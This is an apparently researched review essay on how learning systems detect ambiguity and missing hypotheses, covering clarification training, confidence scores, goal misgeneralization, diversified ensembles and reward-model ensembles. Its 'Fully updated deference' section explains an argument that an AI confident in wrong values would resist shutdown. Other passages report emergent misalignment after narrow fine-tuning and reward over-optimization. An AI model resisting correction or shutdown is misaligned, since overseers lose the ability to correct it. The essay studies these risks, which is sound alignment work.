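A model that can recognize an ambiguous request doesn't necessarily ask about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified many of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. When given the questions to answer, they asked for clarification on at most about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

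Su and Cardie conclude that the models can detect ambiguity but have learned not to report it, because raters reward answers that look useful. If so, training only has to bring out an existing ability. But the evidence for that ability is weaker than the 60–80% figure suggests, because without supporting documents, several models also labeled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that labels 70% of ambiguous questions and 60% of clear ones as ambiguous can barely distinguish between them.

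Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them answer more accurately but ask even less often. The passages also helped them judge clear questions correctly, but not ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suspect that the models treated the presence of passages as a sign that the question had an answer. The newest model they tested was GPT-4.1, so the 5% figure comes from models that are now well out of date.

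### CIGAsk: rewarding a question by its answer

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) train a model to decide when to ask a clarifying question and to ask useful ones. Their method, CIGAsk, uses practice conversations with a simulated user, a second language model that is given the user's intended meaning. The model makes five attempts at each query, and training reinforces those that score above the average of the five.

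An attempt earns up to 1 point for the final answer, depending on how many words it shares with the correct one. Each question then earns an information reward:

0.3 × [ln P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − ln P(correct answer | conversation without it)].

A frozen copy of the model supplies both probabilities. The difference in brackets is limited to between −0.5 and 2, so one question can add at most 0.6 and subtract at most 0.15.

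The last part is the asymmetric bonus. On an ambiguous query, the model gains 0.3 if it asks and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. On a clear query, it loses 0.3 if it asks and gets nothing if it doesn't.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. Suppose the frozen model gives the correct figure a probability of 20% before the user replies "2019" and 80% after. The information reward is then 0.3 × ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 0.42. If the model goes on to answer correctly, its total reward is 1 + 0.42 + 0.30 = 1.72.

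| Query | What the model does | Answer | Information | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Asks which year, answers correctly | 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 1.72 |
| Ambiguous | Asks for "more context", learns nothing, guesses wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ambiguous | Doesn't ask, guesses right | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ambiguous | Doesn't ask, guesses wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear | Answers correctly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
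| Clear | Asks needlessly, answers correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.70 |

The totals simplify the method, because CIGAsk rescales the information reward separately from the other two parts before adding them.

The bonus encourages the model to ask even about some queries that are probably clear. Let q be the chance that a query is ambiguous, given what the model has read. The average bonus is 0.3q − 0.3(1 − q) if the model asks and −0.3q if it doesn't, so asking gives the higher average whenever q is above one third. If the model also gained 0.3 for not asking about clear queries, the threshold would be one half.

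The results fit this calculation. On a test of questions about financial tables, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CIGAsk asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones. Only 16% of the queries in that dataset are ambiguous, so for every 100 queries the model would ask about 14 necessary questions and 22 unnecessary ones. The same training method worked much better on a different base model, Gemma 2, which asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous queries and 3% of clear ones.

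Without the bonus in its reward, the model asked for clarification on only 17% of ambiguous queries. Without the information reward, it still asked on 76%, but its answers after asking were less accurate. When the reward was calculated with the model being trained instead of a frozen copy, the model asked on 23%, perhaps because its own changes kept shifting the reward.

The simulated user also has to be competent. With a weaker one, the model responded with a question to only 46% of ambiguous queries. The weaker simulator's reply matched the user's real intention in only one of eight cases checked. All these figures come from single training runs.

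Li, Wu and Meng also tested the trained model on general-knowledge questions from a dataset called NQ Open. It asked for clarification on 9.4% of them, which they take as a sign that it doesn't ask too often. But Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, the source of NQ Open, are ambiguous. If that share holds here, the model asked about at most about a sixth of the ambiguous questions.

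### CLEAT: asking only when the answer helps

An informative answer isn't always useful. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose, while asking when the user has to arrive would help.

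The observation that gives an agent the most information may not be the most useful for its task. Suppose an agent must guess the result of a coin flip and can ask to see either the result or a random number between 1 and 1,000. The number carries about 10 bits of information and the result only 1 bit, but the number leaves the agent's chance of guessing correctly at 50%, while the result raises it to 100%.

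CLEAT therefore estimates the value of a question from what happens afterwards:

value of asking = average score after asking − average score after carrying on.

The agent can still ask its own questions when it carries on, so the difference measures what this question adds. During training, CLEAT replays the same conversation with the same hidden goal several times. If two runs that carry on score 0.5 and 0.7, and two that first ask about the arrival time both score 0.9, the question's value is 0.3, the difference between the averages. A small network, the controller, learns to predict these values without seeing the hidden goal. After training, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero. This is close to Chow's rule, but the agent learns the benefit of asking from outcomes, so it doesn't have to report an accurate chance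 of error.

The value of asking a question depends on the agent as well as the question. In one test, a user replied that they wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained agent copied this phrase into a flight search, which failed, while the trained agent understood it and found a suitable itinerary. Training can also make a question unnecessary. When asked for a script to average a CSV file, the untrained agent assumed the user meant the first column, while the trained agent wrote a script that lets the user choose the column. CLEAT therefore keeps updating its estimates of a question's value as the agent improves.

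Huang and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model. On IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague and complete instructions, the model responded with a clarifying question to 85.6% of the vague ones. It correctly chose whether to ask a question on 83.95% of all instructions, compared with 77.5% for the best alternative. On a set of airline tasks, it succeeded 35% of the time. When the team chose practice questions by how informative they were instead of how valuable, success fell to 23%, slightly worse than with no guidance.

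Deciding to ask is easier than finding out everything that matters. On another benchmark, AskMind, the model resolved every missing point in only 35% of tasks but answered 48% correctly, so in at least 13% of tasks it reached the right answer with part of the request still unresolved. A test that scores only final answers would count those tasks as complete successes.

The users in the CLEAT tests were simulated, as they were for CIGAsk. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, ran a study with 76 real people and 456 sessions. They removed some of the details from detailed descriptions of images and rewarded a model for recovering them through questions. If the request lacked three details and the model's final description included two of them, it earned two thirds of a point. People who used the trained assistant matched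 a reference image more closely than those who used the untrained one, and answered fewer questions. But they were given the reference image as their goal, while users outside a study often haven't worked out what they want.

Language model agents can also ask each other for clarification. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained AgentAsk, a module that reads each message one agent sends to another and decides whether to ask about it. They had found that 29% of the errors in such messages were missing details and 27% were unclear references. In training, a question earns a point if it resolves the problem and loses one if another question is needed, with a penalty for asking often. AgentAsk raised accuracy by up to 4.69% and added less than 10% to time and cost. The most common error, at 37%, was a wrong or garbled result, which a reader may not be able to spot because the message can look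 complete.

All of these methods measure doubt about a request or message.

### Why confidence scores miss ambiguous questions

A model that doesn't ask questions may still give other signs of uncertainty. Engineers can look at the probability it assigns to its answer, have it state its confidence, or sample several answers and check whether they agree. The last method usually groups answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as the same answer. Recent evidence suggests that these methods work best on questions with one correct answer.

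*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's output probabilities alone don't reveal whether it knows the answer. Suppose a model, asked to name a medication for type 2 diabetes, gives each of three drugs a probability of one third. That output is exactly right if doctors prescribe all three equally often, but if only one drug is correct, it shows that the model doesn't know which.

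Tomov and colleagues measure the model's lack of knowledge by the KL divergence from the true distribution of answers to the model's. Here it is 0 in the first case and ln 3, or 1.10, in the second. For any output over K possible answers, the true distribution could match the model's exactly, or it could put all its probability on the answer the model thinks least likely. The model gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K, so the divergence would be at least ln K. No score calculated from the output alone can distinguish these cases. When Tomov and colleagues tested existing methods on questions with several valid answers, the methods did little better than chance.

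They extend the argument to ensembles. If three models are each certain of a different drug, they disagree as much as possible, yet their average matches the truth in the first case. But this argument is only about the average. Each model is still wrong about the other two drugs, so it is reasonable to say their disagreement reflects a real lack of knowledge.

Tomov and colleagues deliberately left out questions that a clarification could settle. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) includes them, using 539 sets of three related questions. One of the questions is "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." A version with a single answer might ask which faction supported the king, and an ambiguous version might ask which faction supported the king in the war.

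The study tested 16 methods on five models and measured discrimination on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored 0.61 on questions with a single answer, 0.26 on questions with several valid answers, and 0.42 on a mixture of single-answer and ambiguous questions. Every method scored lower on the second and third sets than on the first, but for opposite reasons:

- Several valid answers make a model look too uncertain. If it spreads its probability evenly over four correct answers, each gets only 25%, as if the model were guessing.
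- An ambiguous question makes it look too certain. The model tends to pick one reading and stick to it, so ten sampled answers may all be about the same war.

Stated confidence was the best of the 16 methods on the ambiguous mixture for two of the five models, which gives some support to having models say when they are unsure. Two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, showed the same general decline in a smaller test.

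One response is to look for ambiguity in the question instead of the answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) has the model list a question's possible meanings without answering it. "Who won the championship in 2024?" could refer to many sports, and such a list would show this even if the model would always name the same team. The best versions of this method detected ambiguity more accurately than answer-based methods and used far fewer output tokens. Speed matters in medical use, where *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) calls for faster estimates because users can't wait for repeated sampling.

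Another response is to keep the confidence score and add a separate measure of ambiguity. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that this made errors easier to predict. But the method needs training questions that people have labeled as ambiguous or clear.

### Do the two kinds of uncertainty survive a conversation?

Kirchhof and colleagues make a more basic objection, arguing that the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty breaks down once a system can talk to its user. If a model must answer the Harry Potter question immediately, more training won't reveal which country the user means, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If it can ask, one reply removes the uncertainty, so it looks epistemic. If the user turns out not to know either, it looks aleatoric again. The category depends on whether the model plans to ask another question,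 even though its knowledge of film releases hasn't changed.

Kirchhof and colleagues also show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even without a conversation. Suppose only two hypotheses remain, one under which a picture certainly shows a Soviet tank and one under which it certainly shows an American tank. A measure based on disagreement gives the highest possible uncertainty. A measure based on how many hypotheses remain gives almost none, because training has eliminated all but two. A third type of measure depends on how much training data resembles the picture. Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

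Lin, Lan and colleagues would rather have an agent explain which possibilities it is considering, why it can't decide, and what information would help. They defend distinguishing ambiguous requests from gaps in factual knowledge because the agent should respond to them differently. It should ask the user about an ambiguous request, but look up a missing fact or hand the case over. This works even if the type of uncertainty changes during a conversation, as long as the agent chooses its next step based on the current type.

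Kirchhof and colleagues accept that numbers are better when another program acts on the report, since a program can compare a number with a threshold. They also accept that the two categories remain useful during training, particularly for choosing which cases to label. Their objection therefore applies only to doubt about requests. A user's reply may settle how the model should behave in one conversation, but the gap in its training remains until someone supplies the missing label or comparison.

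### Can a model report gaps in its own training?

In CIGAsk, CLEAT and the image study, the researchers knew what each request had left out, so they could reward the model for noticing. Teaching a model to notice a gap in its training is harder because usually nobody else has noticed the gap either.

The second kind of self-evaluation that Kadavath and colleagues tested is the most promising starting point, since it gives a model some ability to report which facts it failed to learn. But the same training may not work for behavior, for the same reason that held-out pictures from the original two days didn't help in the tank example. The classifier labels all those pictures correctly, so it would learn to report that its answers are always correct, even for an American tank in sunshine. Training it to report uncertainty in that case would take a labeled picture of an American tank in sunshine,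 and an engineer who had one could add it to the original training set instead.

A model might instead learn to recognize gaps in its training feedback in general. Engineers could remove known comparisons from many preference datasets, train a model on each, and reward it for flagging requests that depend on the missing comparisons. They would hope that the model also flags gaps they did not create.

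Engineers could also put the training examples in the prompt, as Tamkin and colleagues did. A language model that reads 100 captions such as "Soviet tank, sunny" and "American tank, cloudy" can notice that tank type and weather always match, and ask which one matters. The model can then treat ambiguous training examples as it would an ambiguous request, but only if the examples fit in the prompt and the captions mention the right feature. Captions for the insect photographs would probably have named the insects and left out the bubbles.

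## Is the intended behavior among the hypotheses considered?

A language model can't ask about the bubbles if the captions leave them out. Version spaces, ensembles and feature matrices have the same weakness, because they compare only the hypotheses or features they start with. If the intended rule is missing, all the remaining hypotheses may agree on a wrong answer, and a method that looks for disagreement will report no doubt. Defenders and critics of these methods disagree about how often this happens and what anyone can do about it.

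The learner in the earlier tank example had three hypotheses and found the right rule by asking two questions. Without the hypothesis "sort by tank type", it would have had only "sort by brightness" and "label the picture Soviet only if the tank is Soviet and the picture is bright". Both still fit every training picture.

| New picture | Brightness | Both | Output | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
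| American tank, sunny | Soviet | American | ⊥, and a person answers "American" | American |
| Soviet tank, sunny | Deleted | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet |
| Soviet tank, cloudy | Deleted | American | American | Soviet |

After one sensible question, the learner is certain of its remaining rule, which labels every Soviet tank under cloud as American. Changing the order of the pictures wouldn't help, since both of the original rules make this mistake. A KWIK learner sees a label only after it outputs ⊥. Because the two rules agree on these tanks, it never does so for them and never sees a label that would expose the mistake. A Bayesian learner would also give "American" a probability of 100% for these tanks, whatever prior probabilities it gave the two rules.

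A label that contradicts every surviving hypothesis shows that the right hypothesis is missing, but a person has to supply that label without the system requesting it. If 5% of new pictures show Soviet tanks under cloud, someone who labels 59 randomly chosen pictures has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Taylor and colleagues describe the same limit for Bayesian classifiers. They say a classifier with a variable for how much light matters would become unsure about pictures whose label depends on that variable, but that having the right variables is quite difficult in practice.

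### Equal in testing, different in use

Engineers usually judge models by their accuracy on held-out data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues retrained production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The retrained versions were about equally accurate on held-out data but behaved differently in stress tests, which measure things like accuracy for separate groups or on altered inputs.

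An ensemble can detect this kind of failure because its members differ. D'Amour and colleagues contrast it with structural failures, in which a model must use the wrong cue to get the best score on the training data. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may reflect information that isn't in the picture, so using them can make any model more accurate on the training data. Ten retrained copies would probably all rely on the ink and agree with each other, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the failure.

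### The coin that agents ignored

Ensemble members can also agree on a wrong answer when the data fits more than one rule, if training always favors the same one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level during training, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. This happened across several random seeds, so an ensemble of such agents would probably have agreed on this wrong behavior.

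Each agent had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, but the actor kept going right in all 114 tests where the agent could pass through the wall. The presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. The two parts had therefore learned different wrong goals, and resolving their disagreement would not have led the agent to the coin.

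Test scores can hide this mistake. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59.1% of levels where the coin had moved, because it collected coins that happened to be on its way. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.5%.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But an engineer has to suspect that the coin's position matters before varying it.

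An agent that can ask for help might make up for an engineer's oversight. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next move when it was uncertain. The agent rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, and asked most often at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking when an observation was flagged as unusual worked better than asking when uncertain, but no better than asking at random moments.

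To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the test levels themselves to decide when the agent should ask. The helper given the game screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, given only the agent's internal features, asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, having learned to ask near ledges instead. This suggests that the agent's features didn't represent the coin. If so, no method based on them could have included "go to the coin" among its hypotheses.

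### Do language models make the same choice?

Those agents were small networks trained on only one game. A language model's training text covers coins, tanks and weather, so the model can probably represent the intended rule. Training may still favor the same wrong rule in every model.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues tested how similarly language models generalize from their training. They fine-tuned five models from four families on narrow sets of bad answers, such as unsafe medical advice, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on other topics. The unsafe medical answers don't determine how a model should answer questions about DIY. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this spread of bad behavior with goal misgeneralization.

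Mukherjee and colleagues converted each rate to a z-score, which turns 16%, 50% and 84% into −1, 0 and 1. For each pair of topics, the results for all models and most training settings fell close to a single line. For medical and DIY advice, the line explained 97% of the variation. Suppose such a line has a slope of 0.5, and a model that is unsafe on 50% of medical questions is unsafe on 16% of DIY questions. A model unsafe on 84% of medical questions should then be unsafe on about 31% of DIY questions, whichever family it comes from.

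There were exceptions. After training on extreme-sports advice, one model had a slope of only 0.16 for medical advice, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others. Two models with the same rate of unsafe answers may also be unsafe on different questions. Even so, the results suggest that mixing model families may add less variety to an ensemble than engineers hope. Changing which layers were trained had more effect. In one comparison, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Training different layers in each ensemble member might therefore produce more useful disagreement than changing their random starts.

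### Training models to disagree

If ordinary training keeps finding the same rule, an engineer can reward models for finding different ones. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this with a method called DivDis. It trains one network with several output heads, each of which makes its own predictions. It needs labeled training pictures and a set of unlabeled pictures from the setting where the model will work. Training minimizes

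Σ (error of head i on the labeled pictures) + λ₁ Σ I(head i, head j) + λ₂ Σ (distance of head i's label proportions from the expected ones).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one head's predictions on the unlabeled pictures reveal about another's, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty. Rewarding disagreement alone could produce a head that reverses another head's answers on the unlabeled pictures while relying on the same feature. Mutual information penalizes this reversal as heavily as copying.

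After training, a person labels the unlabeled pictures on which the heads differ most, and the method keeps the most accurate head. Sometimes a map of the pixels each head uses is enough to choose a head without new labels. In one test, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and one head used the digit while the other used the vehicle.

Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on photographs in which every training waterbird had a water background and every landbird a land background. An ordinary ensemble of two models scored 34.8% accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, and using extra labels to choose the better model raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis scored 82.4% on the same measure. In tests of this kind, it did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. The approach can also help agents.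 *CoinRun* reports that an agent called ACE learned to go for the coin by continuing to train on levels with moved coins, without reward information.

DivDis was less successful on a standard dataset of celebrity faces. It scored 55% on the worst group, compared with 81% for a rival method tuned using group labels. Without those labels, the rival scored 41%.

The mix of unlabeled pictures is also important. Suppose half the unlabeled tanks are Soviet, and consider two possible pairs of heads.

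| Unlabeled pictures in which type and brightness match | Two brightness heads | A type head and a brightness head |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Half | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| None | 1 bit | 1 bit |

DivDis favors the useful pair only in the middle row. In the first row, the unlabeled pictures have the same gap as the labeled ones, so they can't help. In the last row, the type and brightness rules always give opposite answers, so DivDis treats them as if they relied on the same feature.

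*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this pattern in experiments. DivDis did best when the two cues were unrelated in the unlabeled data, while a rival method that penalizes any agreement did best when the cues always conflicted. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabeled data departed from a method's best mix. Using the second-best network architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and using more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement. Benoit and colleagues always selected the best hypothesis found, so better selection could not have prevented these losses. When no head has learned the intended rule, labels can only identify the most accurate of the wrong heads.

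### Doubts that more of the same data cannot settle

Sometimes the intended reward is among the hypotheses, but no amount of one kind of data can single it out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards remain possible when a learner has unlimited data from demonstrations or comparisons.

Suppose pressing a button leads to outcome A half the time and outcome B otherwise. One reward function makes both outcomes worth 1, while another makes A worth 11 and B worth −9. Pressing the button is worth 1 on average under both, so an expert would behave the same way and demonstrations could never distinguish them. This is harmless as long as the odds stay the same. If the button later leads to B 90% of the time, pressing it is still worth 1 under the first reward function but −7 under the second.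 Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds of the outcomes change, a reward function that fits all the old demonstrations can give an action any average value.

A different kind of data, direct comparisons between A and B, can help because it soon shows whether the two are equally good. Inconsistent choices can be more informative than consistent ones. If people always prefer X to Y and Y to Z, the learner can infer the order but not the sizes of the gaps, so it can't determine whether Y is better than a coin flip between X and Z. If they choose X over Y 88% of the time and Y over Z 73% of the time, the gaps are 2 and 1 under the Bradley-Terry model. If Z is worth 0, then Y is worth 1 and the coin flip is worth 1.5 on average, so the coin flip is better. But this works only if people's errors follow that model.

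Economists proved a related result in 2002, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) applies the same caution to rewards learned through RLHF. A learner can still report its doubt correctly if it keeps all the remaining rewards, but not if it picks one and discards the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a harder problem. Suppose someone always chooses coffee over tea. They may like coffee and choose well, or like tea and always choose what they like least. More observations won't show which is true, because both explanations predict every choice.

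In their notation, a planner p turns a reward R into behavior π, so p(R) = π. For any reward, some planner produces the observed behavior. Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward does not solve this problem. If −p is the planner that does with R what p does with −R, then (−p, −R) produces the same behavior as (p, R), and its description adds only two minus signs. Explanations in which the person has no preferences and just follows a fixed habit are even simpler, because they leave out a real person's complicated biases.

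Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about people that observation can't supply. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, assumes that people usually choose the better option and that their errors are random, which rules out the contrary tea lover. But if raters consistently overrate long answers, the same assumption will make a learner increasingly certain that people value length. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't show that every such assumption is unsafe. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some assumptions that a learner could use.

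### Fully updated deference

A system that knows it may be wrong about what people want seems to have a reason to let them correct it. The AI alignment essay *updated deference* argues that this reason can disappear as the system learns.

Suppose a system assigns equal probability to three possible sets of human values. Acting on one of them scores 10 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, which averages 3.3. People know which set is right but are less capable, and would score 7. The system therefore does better by letting them switch it off. But it can also watch people until it has learned their values and then act on them itself, which would score 10. Once it has learned all it can, it expects to score 3 points less by deferring than by acting.

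This is fine if the right values are among the three. If they aren't, the evidence still favors whichever set fits best, and the system becomes confident in the wrong values. When people then try to switch it off, it expects to do better by continuing to run. A capable system might foresee this and resist shutdown even before it has finished learning.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as MIRI's reply to the research program of CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The post's example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color and is unsure only about the color. This AI might ask many questions about color, but its uncertainty would never lead it to ask whether people want paperclips.

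One possible repair, making the system believe that it can't learn people's values by watching them, would remove its reason to defer to them. If people's behavior reveals nothing about the right values, the system has no reason to think they would act on those values. And if its doubt can never be resolved, it will eventually act on the average of its candidate values, just as it would on a fixed goal.

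The essay concedes that most of the problem would disappear if the prior reliably led to the right values, so the dispute is again about realizability, meaning whether the right values are among the hypotheses the learner considers. The prediction that a system will resist correction applies only to systems that plan ahead. But a learner that does no planning can still stop asking questions while it is wrong, as the tank classifier did after a single question.

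### Adding a missing hypothesis

A learner may have to get a missing idea from someone else. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that grows barley and knows about seeds and fertilizer but not about fungus. After a bad harvest, a neighbor explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent adds a variable for fungus and an action for applying fungicide, then works out how they affect the crop. In simulations, such agents learned the best policy even when they started out unaware of factors it depended on.

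The method assumes that the agent's initial concepts are incomplete but not wrong, and that the expert knows the whole problem and gives honest, relevant advice. The barley agent also had a visible sign that something was wrong, whereas a tank classifier that labels Soviet tanks as American gets no such sign unless somebody checks its answers.

### Too many hypotheses

An engineer could instead start with so many hypotheses that the right one is almost certainly included. Soares's worry about wind patterns then becomes serious. Suppose the training data leaves 1,000 features unsettled and people care about three of them. A learner that asks about one feature at a time in random order needs about 250 questions on average to reach the first that matters and about 750 to reach all three.

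People also face too many hypotheses when they learn words. A child who hears "horse" applied to three horses of different breeds won't usually take it to mean "animal" or "any horse except a Clydesdale". If only one animal in 100 were a horse, three animals picked at random would all be horses only once in a million times. "Any horse except a Clydesdale" fits the examples, but words rarely have such meanings. Rejecting a hypothesis because it makes the examples an unlikely coincidence can mislead in the tank example. If the pictures were a random sample of Soviet tanks, it would be extraordinary for all fifty to be in sunshine, so this reasoning favors "Soviet tank in bright light" over "Soviet tank". But the tanks were all in sunshine because someone took all the pictures on one day.

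A language model can supply the other kind of reasoning by predicting what people usually care about, and Merker and colleagues used such predictions to remove irrelevant features. But removing a feature also removes every hypothesis that depends on it. If a model correctly identifies each relevant feature 95% of the time, independently, it has only a 60% chance of keeping all ten features that matter to a task. Adding a second model with independent errors, and keeping every feature that either model identifies, would raise this to about 98%. The second model would not help if it missed the same features as the first.

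It is safer to use the language model to rank features than to delete them. A hypothesis with a prior probability of 1% rises to about 17% after an observation that is 20 times as likely under it as under the alternatives, while one with a probability of zero stays at zero. Ranking helps only if such an observation is made, so some questions or checks must cover features that the model ranks low.

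To test whether a language model's judgments of relevance solve the problem, researchers could collect real cases in which a system learned the wrong rule and someone later discovered why. The cases would have to be newer than the models' training data, because any current model has probably been trained on text about the tanks. Each learner would get the original training data, a pool of unlabeled examples and a limit of, say, 20 questions. One group of learners would delete features that a language model labeled irrelevant, another would only rank features by the model's judgments of relevance, and a third would choose questions without a language model. The researchers would then count how often each group's questions were about the feature that had caused the failure.

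Researchers would need to repeat the test with several model families and compare the failures each one missed. If the families missed different failures, combining their suggestions would cover most of them. If they missed the same ones, and learners without a language model found some of those, the filter would have reduced the number of questions but also excluded failures that a learner could have found without it.

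## Do reward models tuned from one base model disagree where they are wrong?

Language models trained on similar text may fail to detect the same feature. Reward models for language usually have even more in common, because engineers make them by tuning copies of one base model. The reward predictors that Christiano and colleagues trained for Atari games and simulated robots started from random weights, but in a typical ensemble of language reward models, nearly all the weights start out identical. Only a new final layer and the order of the training data differ.

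Defenders of ensembles argue that tuning makes reward models from one base model differ enough for their disagreements to expose many mistakes, while critics argue that the models share too many mistakes for their agreement to be strong evidence of correctness. Who is right depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated.

Suppose K reward models each have errors with standard deviation 1, and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The typical spread between the models is then √(1 − ρ), while the typical error of their average is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

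| Correlation between errors | Typical spread | Error of the average, 5 models | Error of the average, 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

If the reward models' errors are independent, the spread of their scores overstates the error of their average, which is safer than understating it. But the error of the average is about twice the spread when the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8. Adding 45 more models hardly reduces that error, because averaging removes only the errors that the models don't share.

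### Good calibration, weak discrimination

The first serious warning came from *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022). Gleave and Irving built each member of an ensemble by copying a pretrained language model, replacing its last layer with a randomly initialized one that outputs a reward, and tuning the whole network on people's choices between two summaries. They tuned each member on its own random half of the comparisons to make the members more diverse.

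Gleave and Irving first used the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label. At each step, the system drew 16 comparisons from a large pool and picked the one that seemed most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. They tried three ways of picking: the comparison with predicted odds closest to even, the one on which the members' predictions varied most, and the one to which a randomly chosen member gave the highest reward. None of them did significantly better than choosing at random.

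This could have happened because the uncertainty estimates were poor, the selection rules used them badly, or all the comparisons were about equally informative. To test the estimates separately, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They trained a new ensemble on a smaller set of comparisons, with labels drawn at random from this "oracle" model's probabilities. If the oracle gives a summary a 70% chance of winning, an ensemble that also predicts 70% has made no error, even though 30% of the labels would contradict it. Any difference between the two predictions therefore reflects epistemic uncertainty, not label noise.

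The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. If the two quantities have a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.36 means that in about 62% of pairs of cases, the one with the higher variance also has the larger error, compared with 50% by chance. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated against human choices, so checking calibration alone would not have revealed that variance only weakly tracked error.

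Gleave and Irving suspected that the members of their ensemble were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. Tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to what it has already learned, but this also leaves the members little room to differ. They suggested pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one. Extrapolating from their results, they also thought that ensembles of thousands might be good enough. Adding members gives a more precise measure of how much their predictions vary, but it can't reveal an error that every member shares.

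These experiments didn't include an ensemble with different base models, so they couldn't confirm the suspected cause. They also covered only one task, judging summaries. The oracle was a reward model, so any mistake it shared with the ensemble didn't count as an error. The true correlation with human judgments may therefore be lower.

### Evidence that ensembles help

A weak signal might still be useful when a system searches for high rewards, because it may find outputs that a single reward model badly overrates. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a method from Leo Gao and colleagues. A large "gold" reward model stands in for people and labels the training comparisons. Smaller reward models learn from those labels, and a language model is optimized against the smaller models. The gold model then scores the language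 model's outputs. Over-optimization occurs when the smaller models' scores keep rising while the gold score falls.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models from one base model on the same data, with different random seeds. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They combined the five rewards by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

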